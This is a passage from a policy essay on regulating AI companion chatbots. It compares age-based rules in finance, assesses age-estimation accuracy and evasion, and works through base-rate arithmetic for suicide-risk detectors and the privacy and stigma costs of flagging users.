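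One of the failed bills shows how labels can create loopholes. It defined a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. If a court read those as three separate requirements, a company could avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its chatbot still simulated a romantic relationship.

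JCOTS prefers to limit features. Its options include starting every chatbot in a version with little flattery, no simulated empathy and no romantic or sexual conversation, and requiring an account to unlock the rest. Minors' accounts would stay restricted by default, and parents could adjust the settings to suit the child. These options could let a parent turn on romantic role-play for a 13-year-old, so legislators should add an exception. An account also doesn't prove a user's age, and JCOTS takes no position on how companies should check it.

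Age is a crude guide to risk, and lawmakers use it mainly because it is easier to check than loneliness. JCOTS quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity". For example, an isolated 30-year-old with a history of psychosis may be in more danger from a flattering chatbot than a sociable 17-year-old.

### A test that customers can retake

Germany recently began to limit access to turbo certificates by testing what customers know. A turbo certificate is a leveraged bet on the price of an asset such as a share. It expires almost worthless as soon as the price touches a preset level, even if the price recovers a minute later.

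BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, examined about 113 million turbo transactions by some 543,000 retail customers between 2019 and 2023. It found that 74.2% of the customers lost money and that the average loss was €6,358, according to ESMA's *Product intervention measures relating to turbos* (2025).

Firms already had to give these customers an appropriateness test. On average 21% failed, but the rate ranged from 4.5% to 47% across firms, so the tests probably differed as much as the customers did. The law required firms only to warn customers who failed, so those customers could still trade turbos, and at least two firms said that about 90% did.

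Since 16 June 2026, customers have had to pass a standard test before they can buy, according to PayTechLaw's *Turbo Certificates on a Leash*. They must answer all six multiple-choice questions correctly, and a pass lasts at most six months. But firms show customers the right answers to any questions they got wrong and may allow unlimited retries, so customers can pass on the second attempt by remembering the corrections. The test is in effect a short compulsory lesson, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces losses.

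BaFin thinks customers who understand the product and know the odds can decide for themselves. ESMA accepted BaFin's measures as justified and proportionate, but doubted they went far enough and suggested limits on leverage could work better. The Dutch regulator had found average losses of 1.7% on turbos with leverage of up to 30 and 8.6% on those with leverage above 100. It limited leverage on turbos in 2021, and ESMA knew of no serious disruption to the Dutch market afterwards.

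These customers may not lack knowledge. In BaFin's data, about 70% of people who made up to ten transactions lost money, compared with 91% of those who made more than 1,000. Baid reports a similar pattern in India, where 91% of people who had traded for one year lost money, compared with 96.5% of those who had traded for four years in a row. A chatbot quiz could fail for the same reason, since someone who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a night probably knows enough to pass.

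### Income, co-signers and $25,000

American credit card rules use age more carefully. They require an extra check for young applicants but still let those who can manage the risk get a card. Since 2010, applicants under 21 have needed either enough income of their own to make the payments or a co-signer aged 21 or over who shares responsibility for the debt. A 19-year-old electrician who earns enough can get a card alone, while a student with no income needs a co-signer.

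A chatbot rule could copy co-signing by letting 16- and 17-year-olds use long memory if a parent agrees. But a co-signer has good reason to think before signing, because they may have to repay the debt, while a parent can approve a chatbot feature with one careless tap. It is also hard to confirm that the adult who agrees is the child's parent, as *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) points out.

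American regulators recently abandoned a rule that restricted day trading (buying and selling the same investment within a day) based on traders' wealth. Customers using an account that let them borrow from their broker had to keep at least $25,000 in it if they made four or more day trades in five business days. A rich beginner could therefore make as many day trades as they liked, while someone with $24,000 could make only three in that period.

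FINRA, which oversees American brokers, replaced the $25,000 minimum for day traders on 4 June 2026, though brokers have until 20 October 2027 to make the change (*Regulatory Notice 26-10*, 2026). FINRA called the old requirements outdated and said the new ones would give customers more freedom. The new rules require customers to keep enough money in the account to match the risk they carry at any point in the day. Accounts above $2,000 can qualify, according to Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026).

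The new rule makes the limit depend on what customers are doing instead of how rich they are. A chatbot could similarly become more cautious with any user as a conversation gets longer. JCOTS cites research suggesting that very long conversations can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. Without knowing anyone's age or medical history, a company could clear the chatbot's working memory after three hours or run stricter safety checks from then on.

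### Telling a child from an adult

Some features should be closed to children however briefly they use them, so companies still need to know who is a child. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no single method of checking age is good enough. Government ID is accurate, but many people, especially minors, don't have it. Estimating age from a person's face requires only a camera, but it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

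ITIF is more optimistic. It cites the age-estimation company Yoti, which reports a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure means little unless we also know how many adults the system stops, because a system that treated everyone as a child would score 100%.

Suppose a system's age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If it accepts anyone who looks 18 or over, a 17-year-old has about a 34% chance of getting through. If it accepts only people who look at least 23, that chance falls below 1%, but about 79% of 21-year-olds have to prove their age another way. Regulators call the higher cut-off a challenge age. Four of the five social media services examined in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) used face estimation without a challenge age.

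OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour. ITIF reports that OpenAI's system uses signals such as the age of the account and the time of day the person uses it. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version with more filters. An adult misclassified this way can leave that version by taking a selfie.

Ofcom has serious doubts about this kind of inference. It asked four social media services how many users they were treating as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some of the services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed a lot of children. Part of the gap may be because Ofcom also counted people who were not logged in. The comparison did not include OpenAI's system, which may be more or less accurate.

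Rescorla and colleagues recommend behavioural signals only as a backup, since a company can't use them to judge a new user. This limitation matters more for sexual role-play, which a child could start on the first day, than for a feature such as long memory, which takes time to become risky.

In 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats, its main feature, for minors. JCOTS reports that the company runs minors' accounts on a separate, more conservative model that blocks sexual and violent material. Ending the chats can protect only the minors whom Character.AI recognises as minors.

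### Getting round the checks

A sample of 32 British services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. Ofcom says that evasion appears low, although children who have got round a check may not admit it.

Children can avoid age checks by using sites that don't have them, and almost half of the pornography services that children visited had none. Some children also get past the checks. Just over one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on Britain's three most popular dating apps in December 2025, although dating apps are for adults only and the ones Ofcom examined were checking ages.

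Rescorla and colleagues write that a teenager can get past an age check by borrowing a parent's credit card, asking an older friend to unlock a phone, sending a fake video to the camera or using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. They conclude that no system could keep out every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults.

They also point out that minors have less reason to evade a safer default than a complete block. A 15-year-old may not bother to fake their age to get ChatGPT's night-time messages back, but might try very hard to regain access to an AI companion they talk to every day. This is a good argument for limiting features where possible and blocking whole products only when nothing milder would work.

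### Finding users in distress

Detecting distress is harder than estimating age, largely because distress is much rarer. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's million users are at risk of suicide, about the share of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

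| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,500) | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk (998,500) | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The share of flags that are right is

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Half the flags would be right if the detector wrongly flagged about 0.14% of people who are not at risk, instead of 1%, and still caught the same share of people who are at risk.

Predicting age is an easier task. If 100,000 of the million users were minors, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of adults would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct, even though its false positive rate is five times the distress detector's.

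Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If the distress detector ran every week and its mistakes fell on people at random, within a year it would flag about 41% of the users who were never at risk. In practice, the share would probably be lower because the detector would flag some of the same people repeatedly, such as novelists who write about suicide. A company that restricted features permanently after one flag could still restrict a large share of its users.

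### What a 12% chance can justify

With these figures, there are about 7.4 wrong flags for every right one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk at least 7.4 times as much as it harms a person who isn't.

| Response to a flag | Harm if the flag is wrong | Is 12% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the user is safe and offer a crisis line | A moment's annoyance | Yes |
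| Pause unprompted messages and romantic role-play for a few days | Inconvenience, or distress for an attached user | Probably, if the chatbot keeps talking |
| Tell a parent | Lost trust, and danger in some homes | Only after a further check |
| Close the account or call emergency services | Lost support, or a frightening visit | No |

According to JCOTS, the other failed Virginia bill would have required a company to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If a company relied on this detector, nearly 10,000 of its 11,335 notifications would be about people who were not at risk, and emergency services might soon stop taking its notifications seriously.

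Having trained staff review all the flagged conversations would help. Suppose they correctly recognise 80% of the people at risk and 95% of the others. They would confirm 1,080 people who are at risk and about 499 who are not, so 68% of the confirmed flags would be right. But the two stages together would miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk, and staff would read the private conversations of more than 11,000 people. Telling a parent might be justified at 68%, unless the child has said that the parent is the danger.

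A correct flag still doesn't show which feature is unsuitable for the user. For example, someone who is suicidal after losing a job may find the chatbot's memory feature helpful. Pausing a feature for a few days is reasonable as a precaution, but a longer restriction needs evidence that the feature makes things worse for similar users.

### Privacy, stigma and lost help

Age checks create privacy risks for everyone, including the adults they are meant to let through. Most of the common systems ask people to identify themselves or send an image of their face. If an outside company does the checking, it learns who the person is and which service they want to use. Rescorla and colleagues point out that nothing technical stops that company and the service from matching their records.

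More private systems exist, but few services use them. Software on a phone can check the user's age and block restricted features itself. Or the phone can prove that the user is over 18 without revealing who they are, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. Both are good answers to the privacy objection to age checks.

They don't help with distress, because the detector has to analyse what people write. The chatbot has to process those messages anyway, so the greater danger is a lasting record that someone was once suicidal, which a company could use for advertising or sell in a bankruptcy. A regulator could require companies to use these records only for safety and delete them after a week.

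Stigma is harder to deal with. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt and finds the chatbot more restricted afterward may stop being honest with it. ITIF notes that stigma already keeps some people from mental health care. Explaining the change and letting the user contest it would help, but users would still learn from even a polite explanation that software has classified them as at risk.

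Restrictions can also take away help. In a Common Sense Media survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who had used AI companions said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in real life. Those are self-reports, but ending all their conversations might deprive some of them of something useful. Limiting one feature usually takes away less, but memory should be limited selectively, so that a chatbot can forget a romantic storyline and still remember that the user talked about dying yesterday.

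A company could avoid some of these problems by applying the same defaults to every adult. Romantic role-play and unprompted messages could be off at first, and any adult could turn them on without proving that they were well. The company would not have to label anyone as vulnerable, although the people most drawn to a risky feature might be the first to turn it on. Baid suggests a cooling-off period before traders can raise loss limits they have set themselves. A chatbot company could make everyone wait a day before romantic role-play starts, which would give someone who asked for it late at night a chance to change their mind.
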